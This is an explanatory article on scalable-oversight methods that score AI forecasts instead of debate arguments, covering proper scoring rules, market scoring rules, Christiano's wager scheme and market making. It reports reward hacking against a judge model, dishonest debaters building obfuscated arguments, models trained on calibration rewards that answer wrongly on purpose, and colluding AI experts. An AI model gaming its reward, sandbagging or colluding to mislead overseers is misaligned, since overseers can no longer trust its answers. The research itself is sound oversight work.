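# Scoring predictions instead of arguments in AI oversight: judge forecasts, scoring rules and deferred outcomes

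## What debate cannot reward, and what can be scored instead

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot check for themselves. Its methods usually train a model with a reward, so someone has to decide when to give it. In debate, one of the oldest proposals, two AI systems argue about an answer and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. A smaller group of proposals scores predictions instead of arguments. The model states a probability, and the developer later compares it with what the judge came to believe, what happened in the world, or what a better-informed forecaster reported. These schemes interest researchers because debate has trouble rewarding a model that is right but cannot explain why.

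### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and might be told to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to maximise its chance of winning. The debate is there for training, and in ordinary use the model gives only its opening answer. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regarded as an empirical matter.

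The prime-counting example from Irving and colleagues shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some number so enormous that no judge could count them. The first debater, Alice, states a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half's count in the same way, and they continue until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge follows a single path through an exponentially large tree of claims. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play such games can settle any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both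 debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to point to.

Developers now train language models in roughly this way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which Alice proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises it, and a language model judges whether Alice is correct. The judge's verdict is the training reward. When the team instead trained a single model directly against the judge, the model learned to fool it, and true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between that baseline and training on the correct answers. Mathematics suits debate well, though, because a solution is already a chain of steps and Bob can attack any one of them.

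### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had pairs of people who knew some physics debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less. The problems were simple to state but counterintuitive, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that most came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The researchers found tricks that let dishonest debaters win, such as evading questions or shifting the meaning of a word, and changed the rules to block them. But they found no rule to block obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater could often construct. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false answer, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

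Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its two factors is much harder. Two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, reports that the number fails a primality test, and offers a proof that any number that fails the test is composite. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X, and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and no prime factor greater than X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one was false could find a factor by repeating the question with different values of X.

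Taken literally, the first split is too easy for the honest debater. One of the two factors lies below the number's square root and the other lies above it, so for any X the honest debater can name a claim that is certainly false. The task becomes hard when the dishonest debater starts dividing the range below the square root, which holds exactly one factor. Making about a thousand correct choices in a row there would amount to factoring the number. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a tidier version, in which the dishonest debater divides all the integers up to the target into intervals, claims that each contains no factor, and subdivides whichever interval the opponent picks. They also propose a partial remedy, a form of debate in which one side only assigns probabilities to the other side's subclaims.

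The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, claiming that it contains an error at an unknown location. Both arguments then look much the same to the judge. Any step the judge checks in either one turns out to be correct, except on the very rare occasion when a check of the dishonest argument lands on a factor.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular case would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could point out that finding a mistake in a short proof is far easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find one counts in the proof's favour. The example also does not depend on RSA-2048 staying unfactored, because any other problem with a flaw that is easy to prove but hard to find would work. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had factored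 a smaller number of the same kind with an AI model's help, but considered RSA-2048 still out of reach for classical computers. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Barnes and Christiano give an easy way to construct such problems. A dishonest debater defending a false conclusion F picks a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one is wrong, but a debater who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which. The dishonest debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new claim that is as likely to be true as false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, one of them false, and a judge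 who checks a hundred at random has roughly a one in ten chance of finding it.

A ban on long, fragile arguments would also exclude some honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees for two of their physics problems, each tree had around 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly at the ends of the branches, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

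In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that they had not robustly shown in an experiment that the strategy works. They had constructed a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater with practice could produce them in general. The recipe's logic is sound, but the physics debates do not establish how often a trained model would find and use it against a real judge.

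### Two ways of knowing

Obfuscated arguments matter more because an honest debater often cannot tell the judge how they know the answer. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that people and models know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, or by learning from data and generalising, as in recognising a pattern. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. Its designers hoped that most of what a model learns from data would also be supported by some argument, however long, that a person could follow, and that the debaters could lead the judge through the disputed part.

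The case of human experts is a reason to doubt this. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson can verify step by step. This is partly because experts use concepts the layperson lacks, and an argument that is short in those concepts becomes very long without them. The long version also has a different structure, so the expert's instincts may not help find an error in it. The expert may also trust the concepts because they have worked before, not because they follow from anything simpler. Barnes gives the example of a physicist who has done many problems and feels that one approach will come out clean and another messy, a feeling that is evidence but that a layperson can't inspect.

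In principle, a model that learned a rule of thumb in training could defend it the way Alice defended her count of primes. It would state the rule's success rate on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge whichever figure looked wrong. As Barnes explained on AXRP, no sensible model could do this, because after training it would have the rule but no record of how often the rule had succeeded.

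A reasonable theoretical objection is that some version of the model's reasoning must exist in steps that people can judge. The model's reasoning and human judgement are both computations, and on a standard assumption in computer science, either can simulate the other without an astronomical slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) accepts this premise but argues that the slowdown can still be too large to be practical. The version that people can judge might be as long as the model's whole training corpus, even though the model's own shortcut takes only a moment, so a judge with limited time could not check it.

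Unargued knowledge here means what a model has learned from patterns in data and can state as an answer or a probability, but cannot justify step by step. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people may not want answers no one can explain, since systems that give them may be less trustworthy, and that little would be lost by waiting for explainable ones if the delay were acceptable. Barnes and Christiano worry instead that a model recommending a plan may predict a consequence its overseers would hate, and that the overseers may never hear of it if they can learn only what the model can argue for.

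### A forecast without reasons

A drug candidate is about to enter its final trial, on which approval depends. The judge knows little about the drug, but knows that about half the candidates at this stage pass, and so starts at 50%. An AI trained on the records of thousands of earlier candidates puts the chance at 20%. When the judge asks why, the AI can't give any reason, such as a mechanism, a worrying side effect or a flaw in an earlier study. But suppose its estimates are reliable, in that about one in five of the candidates it rates at 20% go on to pass.

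The difference between the two probabilities determines whether the trial is worth running. If the trial costs $100 million and a success brings in $300 million, a 50% chance of success means an expected gain of $50 million, and a 20% chance means an expected loss of $40 million. The company has to decide whether to run the trial even if it ignores an AI that cannot explain itself, and here ignoring the AI leads to the worse decision.

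This AI would do badly in a debate. Its opponent argues for 50%, citing the record of past trials, and asks it to name anything unusual about this drug. The AI can't, so a reasonable judge sides with the base rate. After enough rounds, training will teach the AI to answer 50% or to make up a reason for answering 20%.

Rewarding debaters for winning causes trouble even when they do have reasons. Barnes and Christiano noticed this when they let debaters state probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whichever number came closer to the truth will reward the exaggeration 98 times in 100. Their solution was to score the probabilities for such claims instead of counting wins, using a formula that gives the honest number the best score on average. They kept the debate itself. A developer can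 go further and reward the AI for its 20% alone, without requiring it to defend the figure.

### What to score the forecast against

To reward a bare probability, the developer must eventually score it against an event or verdict, which is called the forecast's resolution. The 20% forecast could have any of three resolutions.

*The judge's belief after discussion.* The judge spends an hour on the drug, hears evidence and objections, perhaps from other AI systems, and then states a probability. If the judge ends at 45%, the developer can score the 20% as a prediction of that 45% the same day. The AI has then forecast the judge's belief, and facts about the drug matter only to the extent that they influence that belief.

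The company runs the trial, and in four years the drug has passed or failed. The developer then scores the 20% prediction against that result and ignores what the judge believed in the meantime. Scoring a prediction only once the outcome is known is called outcome-deferred resolution.

*Another informed report.* If the company cancels the trial, possibly because of the 20% forecast, there will never be a result to score against. The developer can instead ask a forecaster with more information, such as a second model with access to unpublished laboratory data. If that forecaster says 15%, the developer scores the 20% against the 15%.

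Someone who sets out to build such a scheme has a run of decisions to make, roughly in this order because the later ones depend on the earlier:

1. Which formula turns a stated probability and its resolution into a reward.
2. Whether to pay for predictions of the judge's final belief, and which kinds of knowledge a model paid in that way would have reason to report.
3. Whether to keep a debate after all and score probabilities inside it.
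4. Which forecasts to score against observed outcomes.
5. How to train and use the model during the years before an outcome arrives.
6. What to do about questions that nobody will ever check.
7. How to stop a predictor from changing the very thing it is predicting.
8. What tests the scheme should pass before anyone relies on it.

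## Choosing a scoring rule for stated probabilities

The most obvious rule scores a forecast in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. An AI that gives a drug a 20% chance of passing gets 20 points if the drug passes and 80 if it fails. If the AI believes 20%, it expects 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 68 points for saying 20%, but 80 points for saying 0%. Training on this rule therefore pushes the AI to report 0% or 100% instead of what it believes, and the developer can no longer tell a 20% chance from none.

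### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome does best in expectation by stating the probability it believes, and strictly proper if stating any other probability does worse. Strictness matters because a developer may learn very little from probabilities stated under a rule that is only proper. Suppose the forecaster scores 1 if the outcome it called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% gains nothing by lying, but it would score just as well by saying 51% or 99%.

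Most developers use one of two strictly proper rules. Here, q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- The Brier loss is (q − y)². It is a penalty, so lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. It is a reward that never rises above zero, so higher is better.

Publications use different sign conventions for scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that the standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), treats higher scores as better, while most recent work treats lower scores as better.

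The proof that the Brier loss is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes p and states q expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster has no control over the last term, which measures how uncertain the event is. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only best one. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the two rules give these averages:

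| Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. Leonard Savage described them all in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result. An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against its belief, forms a curve. If a forecaster instead always states q, its expected score is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't, so the plot is a straight line. That line touches the curve at q, where the statement is honest. If the curve bends upward everywhere, the line lies below it at every other point, so a forecaster that misstates its belief always expects a lower score. Any such curve yields a strictly proper rule, and all strictly proper rules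 arise this way.

The rules differ in which errors they penalize most. The company in the drug example should run its trial if the chance of success is above one third, so an inexact forecast leads it to the wrong decision only if the forecast falls on the wrong side of one third. Other decisions have other thresholds, and Mark Schervish showed that a proper rule in effect takes a weighted sum of the losses over all of them. The Brier loss weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold.

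### Winning is the wrong target

A proper scoring rule loses its effect if the developer only looks at who scored better. In Barnes and Christiano's example, counting wins favours a dishonest debater who says 99.99% over an honest one who says 98%, because the dishonest debater scores better whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.020, when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. The expected change is 0.98 × 0.020 − 0.02 × 5.3, a loss of about 0.086 nats per question (a nat is the unit of a score that uses natural logarithms).

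The training algorithm can also reintroduce win-counting. Group-relative policy optimisation, a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same question and adjusts each one's reward by how far it is above or below the group's average. Subtracting the average does no harm, but the standard version also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. With two forecasts, 98% and 99.99%, this division turns every reward into plus or minus one, whatever the margin, so the model is again learning to win. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) omits the division to keep rewards on the scoring rule's scale. Weather forecasters have a similar problem with skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are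 generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

Barnes and Christiano also found that separate probabilities can mislead the judge when answers depend on one another. Suppose the dishonest debater asserts A and B, which together would refute the honest answer. The honest debater does not know which is false, but has other grounds for thinking that they can't both be true. If it gives each 50%, a judge who multiplies the two will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Conditioning each answer on the earlier ones solves this. The honest debater gives A 50%, then gives B 0% on the assumption that A is true, so the chance that both are true comes out as zero.

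The logarithmic score suits this arrangement because ln P(A) + ln P(B given A) = ln P(A and B). A debater therefore scores the same for a pair of true claims whether it states them together or one at a time. Conditioning does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, though. If exactly one of 1,024 claims is false and an honest debater has no idea which, it would give the first claim a 99.9% probability of being true, and the last a 0% probability given that all the others are true. Those probabilities are consistent, but they do not help the judge find the false claim.

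### Paying for the improvement

If several models forecast the outcome for the same drug in turn and the developer gives each one its full score, the second can score as much as the first by repeating its number. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) solves this with a market scoring rule, which gives each reporter the score of its own report minus the score of the previous one. In the logarithmic version, a reporter who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from r to r′ receives b × ln(r′/r), where b is a constant the developer chooses. The previous report is fixed before a reporter's turn, so subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best. A reporter with nothing to add can repeat the last number and receive zero.

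Suppose b is $100 and the sponsor sets the initial forecast for the drug at 50%. One model moves the forecast to 20%, and a second, which has seen unpublished laboratory data, moves it to 15%.

| Change in the forecast | Payment if the drug fails | Payment if the drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| 20% to 15% | $6.06 | −$28.77 |
| Total | $53.06 | −$120.40 |

The total equals what a single reporter would have received for moving the forecast straight from 50% to 15%. This holds for any number of reports, because each score in between is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last score minus the first. If r₀ is the starting probability of the eventual outcome and r_T the final one, the sponsor pays b × (ln r_T − ln r₀). Since ln r_T is never above zero, the sponsor loses at most −b × ln r₀. This limit is b × ln 2, or $69.31 here, for a yes-or-no question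 that starts at 50%, and b × ln N for N answers that start out equally likely.

In an earlier paper, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson explains the motive for market scoring rules. An ordinary betting market fails when few people want to trade, and a plain scoring rule leaves the sponsor to merge several opinions. A market scoring rule works with one reporter or many and always has a single current forecast.

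Hanson also gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the bet carries no information about whether it will rain on Monday, so the probability of rain on Monday should not change. He proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule guarantees this. Newer designs build on the logarithmic rule, including the one in *Evidence Markets* by Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), which also pays for evidence.

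A small improvement earns very little under any of these rules. If the 15% is right, the second model's expected profit is only 84 cents, although it will actually either gain $6.06 or lose $28.77. It would take about 220 independent questions like this one before the expected average profit was as large as the typical error in that average. A Brier version would need about 200, so changing the rule hardly helps. Raising b does not help either, because it scales the random variation along with the profit. But b can be used to make some questions count for more than others. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests setting b according to the question's importance and lowering it once key information becomes public.

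### Brier or logarithmic

The Brier loss can never exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens would outweigh everything else in a training run. Developers therefore clip extreme probabilities before scoring them. Turtel and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, so the worst possible score was about −6.9. Clipping weakens the rule near 0% and 100%, where it is most useful. The debater who says 99.99% is now scored as if it had said 99.9%, and its expected loss from not giving the honest 98% falls from 0.086 to about 0.041. Clipping also removes any incentive for the model to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

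Even after clipping, the logarithmic score is far more sensitive to rare events than the Brier loss. Suppose a model believes that a plan has a 1% chance of ending in disaster but reports 0%. The expected penalty is 0.0001 under the Brier loss and about 140 times as large, 0.014, under the clipped logarithmic score. For a more ordinary exaggeration, such as reporting 90% when the model believes 70%, the logarithmic penalty is only about four times the Brier penalty. An overseer who mainly wants to learn about small chances of disaster therefore has good reason to choose the logarithmic score. The Brier loss is safer when the record of outcomes contains mistakes, because one wrongly recorded outcome adds at most 1 to the loss of a confident and correct forecaster.

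### Training language models on forecasts

Turtel and colleagues tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. They gave the model only articles published before a cutoff date, and it wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. The reward depended only on the probability and the outcome, not on the reasoning. They repeated the training with five strictly proper rules and tested each resulting model on 965 new questions.

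They measured calibration as well as the Brier loss. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies when forecasts are grouped into bins by stated probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier loss of 0.204.

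| Training reward | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Rule weighted towards thresholds near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Every rule did better than no training. The logarithmic and Brier rewards produced about equal accuracy, and the averages were still almost the same (0.165 and 0.166) when the team trained three models with each. The logarithmic models were better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), although one was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. The rule that concentrates on thresholds near 50% did worst, which is unsurprising because most of the events were unlikely. The results come from one model and one set of questions, but they show that a developer can improve a model's probabilities without judging its arguments.

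### Training language models to rate their own answers

Most experiments of this kind ask a model to answer a question and state how confident it is in the answer. Developers usually train with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no incentive to report doubt. If the model assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of options and picks one at random according to those probabilities, the developer can fix this by subtracting the chosen option's probability from the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) shows that, averaged over the random picks, training then follows the gradient of half the Brier loss. *SanSi* (2026) compared this reward with ordinary supervised training in three runs each. The reward gave similar accuracy, about 72%, and lower calibration error in every run, for example 0.071 against 0.100 in the second.

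Free-form answers raise a harder problem because the model has some control over the event it is forecasting, which is whether its own answer is correct. The guarantee of a proper scoring rule assumes that the forecaster has no such control. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If it tries and honestly states 30%, its expected Brier loss is 0.21. If it deliberately writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, its loss is zero.

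Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on four sets of questions, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four when the reward was purely Brier or purely logarithmic. By the end of training, such a model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

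Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already proposed giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. The proof works for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough, but it fails for the unclipped logarithmic score. According to Tan and colleagues, a model that receives 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. If the developer instead subtracts twice the Brier loss, the threshold is 50%.

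Models trained on these flawed mixtures lost a larger share of their accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. On a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, doubling the Brier loss cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. Without the doubling, the Brier loss left accuracy almost unchanged. A logarithmic score scaled down to about a fifth did not visibly reduce accuracy either.

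On a similar set of reading questions, Damani and colleagues compared their reward with the usual reward for correctness, using a 7-billion-parameter model. With their reward, calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. In mathematics, calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was almost the same. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a sharp drop in calibration error and slightly higher accuracy with a reward of 2qy − q², which is the same formula rearranged. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

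Damani and colleagues' model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write such an analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to elicit probabilities that a model cannot justify, although the model still reasoned in writing about the answer itself.

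A developer can also remove the model's control over what it is forecasting. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer first, then kept the answer fixed and trained only the stated confidence, using a clipped logarithmic score. The model cannot gain by answering badly, because the reward isn't used to train the answer. They report much better calibration, including on kinds of questions the model had not trained on.

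Oversight depends heavily on how well calibration carries over to new kinds of questions, because developers can train only on questions whose answers they eventually learn. When Damani and colleagues tested their model trained on reading questions on six other sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21. This was better than the original model (0.40) and the model trained on correctness alone (0.46), but seven times its error on the kind of question it was trained on. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

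## Paying for predictions of the judge's final belief

Many of the most important questions have no known answer to train on, but a developer can still reward the AI based on the judge's opinion. One design rewards an expert for changing the judge's mind. Another has experts bet on what the judge will think, and a third trains one model to predict the judge's opinion while a second model tries to make that prediction wrong.

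### Paying a liar for each change of mind

In *how to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace imagines an employer deciding whether to follow a plan that an expert has plenty of evidence about. The employer can check that each piece of evidence is genuine but can't tell what the expert is leaving out, so the expert can probably make a case for or against the plan by choosing what to show. The employer can't offer a bonus for the truth without knowing what it is.

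Grace suggests paying the expert each time the employer changes their mind within a set period. If the employer is about to settle on the wrong conclusion, the expert still holds evidence that would correct it, and can earn one more payment by sharing it. The expert therefore earns the most by leaving the employer with the conclusion that all the evidence supports, although the employer may not have seen all of it. The expert doesn't have to understand or share the employer's values, so Grace thinks the scheme also works for questions about what the employer ought to do.

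The employer can cheat by refusing to admit that they changed their mind. Grace proposes that the employer commit in advance to act on the belief they last declared, or to bet on it if no action depends on it. An employer who hides a change of mind to avoid a payment then has to act or bet on a belief they no longer hold.

The payments have to continue after the first change of mind. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows what happens if a buyer pays only once, for the immediate effect on their belief. The buyer gives an event a 10% chance. The seller knows a claim that would raise this to 40%, and a correction that would then lower it to 20%. If the buyer uses the logarithmic score and judges by their new belief, the claim alone seems to improve the forecast by 0.31 nats, but the claim and correction together by only 0.044,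 so the seller does better to withhold the correction. If the buyer keeps paying for each change in the probability, the seller can make a second sale by revealing the correction.

Repeated payments create a different problem by making it profitable to reveal evidence slowly. According to Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), Paul Christiano concluded that Grace's scheme was untenable because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces. Suppose the employer starts with odds of 2 to 3 that the plan is good, or 40%, and the expert has eight pieces of evidence, five that double the odds and three that halve them. If the expert shows all eight at once, the odds rise to 8 to 3, or 73%, and the employer changes their mind once. If the expert alternates between evidence for and against, the odds swing between 4 to 3 and 2 to 3, and the employer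 changes their mind seven times before reaching the same 73%. Splitting the evidence into smaller pieces would allow even more reversals.

### Betting on what Judy will believe

Christiano had his own design for getting the truth out of experts. Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers*, written in 2014 and reposted in 2020, concerns two experts, Alice and Bob, who disagree about something and both want to persuade Judy. Judy knows less than they do and has little time. Christiano had in mind people who delegate decisions to very intelligent machines, so the scheme is careful with Judy's time and wasteful with everyone else's. In its simplest form it works like this:

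1. Alice and Bob each say at what odds they would bet that Judy will side with them after hearing the whole argument.
2. If their odds roughly agree, Judy takes the probability those odds imply and doesn't hear the argument.
3. If each of them is too confident for their odds to agree, Judy offers to bet against both. She raises the stakes until either their odds come together or her guaranteed profit is enough to pay for her time.
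4. If the profit is enough, she hears the argument, decides who is right and settles the bets.

Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of convincing Judy, and the argument would take $100 worth of Judy's time. Each is willing to risk $200 to win $100. Judy accepts both bets, paying the winner $100 and collecting $200 from the loser. She keeps $100 whoever wins, so the money gives her no reason to favour either side. She needs to raise the stakes because small bets reveal little. Christiano points out that Alice would probably risk ten cents to win one cent if it got her a chance to persuade Judy.

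Betting on a whole question saves time only when the experts roughly agree, so Christiano also lets them bet on parts of it. In an argument about the minimum wage, Alice might summarise a study in two sentences. If Bob thinks her summary is misleading, he offers another, and they bet on which one Judy would find more helpful at that point in the argument. If they settle on the same odds, Judy relies on those. Otherwise, she collects her profit and hears a smaller argument about the study, in which Alice and Bob can bet on further claims.

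Judy must interpret each claim as she would have at the start. If Bob says an algorithm is efficient, he can't win by explaining later that computer scientists use "efficient" in a technical sense, unless Judy would have understood it that way at the start.

Christiano's example is a dispute over the number of trees in North America. If both experts know the facts and Alice lies about the total, they can narrow the dispute down to the trees on one hill, much as the debaters in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example narrow theirs down to a single number. But here Alice should be unwilling to bet much on a number she knows is false, so most lies should fail long before anyone has to visit the hill. If the experts have different information, neither is certain of winning, and Judy can tell from their odds how much doubt remains. The method shares debate's weakness against obfuscated arguments,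 since Bob can bet against the false part of Alice's case only if he knows which part it is.

Judy's profits come from the experts, so they have a reason to settle their disagreements without her. If Alice and Bob each think they have a 60% chance of winning, they can't both be right, and Judy profits from the disagreement. They would do better to revise their odds after doing more research, consulting another expert or paying for a few minutes of Judy's opinion on the main issue.

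#### Attention points

In the full version, Christiano replaces money with attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. Judy hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the question. She hears a dispute only if her profit in points is larger than the number of minutes it will take. An expert who runs out of points can't make any more claims.

An honest expert who stakes too much on a few claims could lose all their points through bad luck. Christiano's rule of thumb is that for N similar claims, no bet should be larger than 1/√N of the total pool. With a pool of 600 points and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points per claim. Even then, luck typically shifts the combined result of 100 even bets by about 600 points, which is the whole pool. The stakes total 6,000 points, so a pool worth 600 minutes of attention can support bets on claims that would take ten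 times as long to hear. If the claims rest on further claims with their own bets, that ratio can grow exponentially.

Christiano left some details open, including how Judy should estimate the length of an argument she hasn't heard. She could guess, or Alice and Bob could bet on the length too.

#### Rich experts and colluding experts

In the comments on the 2020 version, cousin_it objected that the odds will depend on who is richer, because a rich expert can afford more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as an expert is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who expect Judy to believe a claim aren't willing to risk that much between them, the scheme fails unless she risks some of her own time by giving them a budget of minutes to bet with. The budget must be large compared with the disagreement. This objection is less serious for AI systems, because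 the developer decides how many points each one gets.

The same reader also worried that on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy, and found this especially frightening if they were AIs. Christiano accepted much of this. The scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and it fails even on a yes-or-no question if both want Judy to say yes. When there are more possible answers than experts, it is less likely that any expert happens to favour the right one. Christiano was relying on some experts arguing for the truth "because it is the truth". A developer can assign two models to opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, but that doesn't help when neither side has proposed the right answer.

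Another reader, lionhearted, doubted that experts would bet freely. Someone who is 99% sure of a claim might still refuse to bet on it at 80 to 1, because if a careful opponent is willing to accept, they have reason to suspect they've made a mistake. Some of this caution helps Judy, since it brings the experts' odds together without her, but too much would leave her with no bets to learn from.

### Market making

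Hubinger's proposal replaces the bettors with a model that predicts the judge. Market making trains two models on the same question. The market maker predicts what the judge will believe at the end, and the adversary earns its reward by finding arguments that change the prediction. For a yes-or-no question, one run goes as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the judge will give at the end.
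2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to move the market maker's next prediction furthest. It can consult the market maker while it writes.
3. The market maker reads the new argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability.
5. The developer scores each prediction against the judge's final probability, scores each argument by how far it moved the next prediction, and uses the scores to train both models.

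After many such runs, the developer deploys the market maker and discards the adversary. Hubinger expects the adversary to be of little use by itself, because what counts as a good argument keeps changing as the market maker learns.

#### A run with numbers

Suppose the question is whether a drug will pass its final trial. The market maker first predicts that the judge will end at 60%. The adversary cites an earlier study in which most patients improved, and the prediction rises to 85%. The adversary then argues that the patients in that study were unusually healthy, and the prediction falls to 70%. A third argument leaves it at 70%. The judge reads all three arguments and ends at 70%.

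The simple loss formulas below fit Hubinger's description, but they may differ in detail from the original proposal. The market maker's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the judge's final belief. The adversary's loss is minus the distance its argument moved the prediction, so a larger move means a lower loss. No prediction follows the last argument, so the adversary's loss for that argument uses the judge's final belief instead.

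| Round | Prediction | Market maker's loss | Next value | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.0100 | 85% | −0.25 |
| 2 | 85% | (0.85 − 0.70)² = 0.0225 | 70% | −0.15 |
| 3 | 70% | (0.70 − 0.70)² = 0 | 70% | 0 |

A logarithmic loss gives 0.632, 0.683 and 0.611 for the three predictions, which puts them in the same order.

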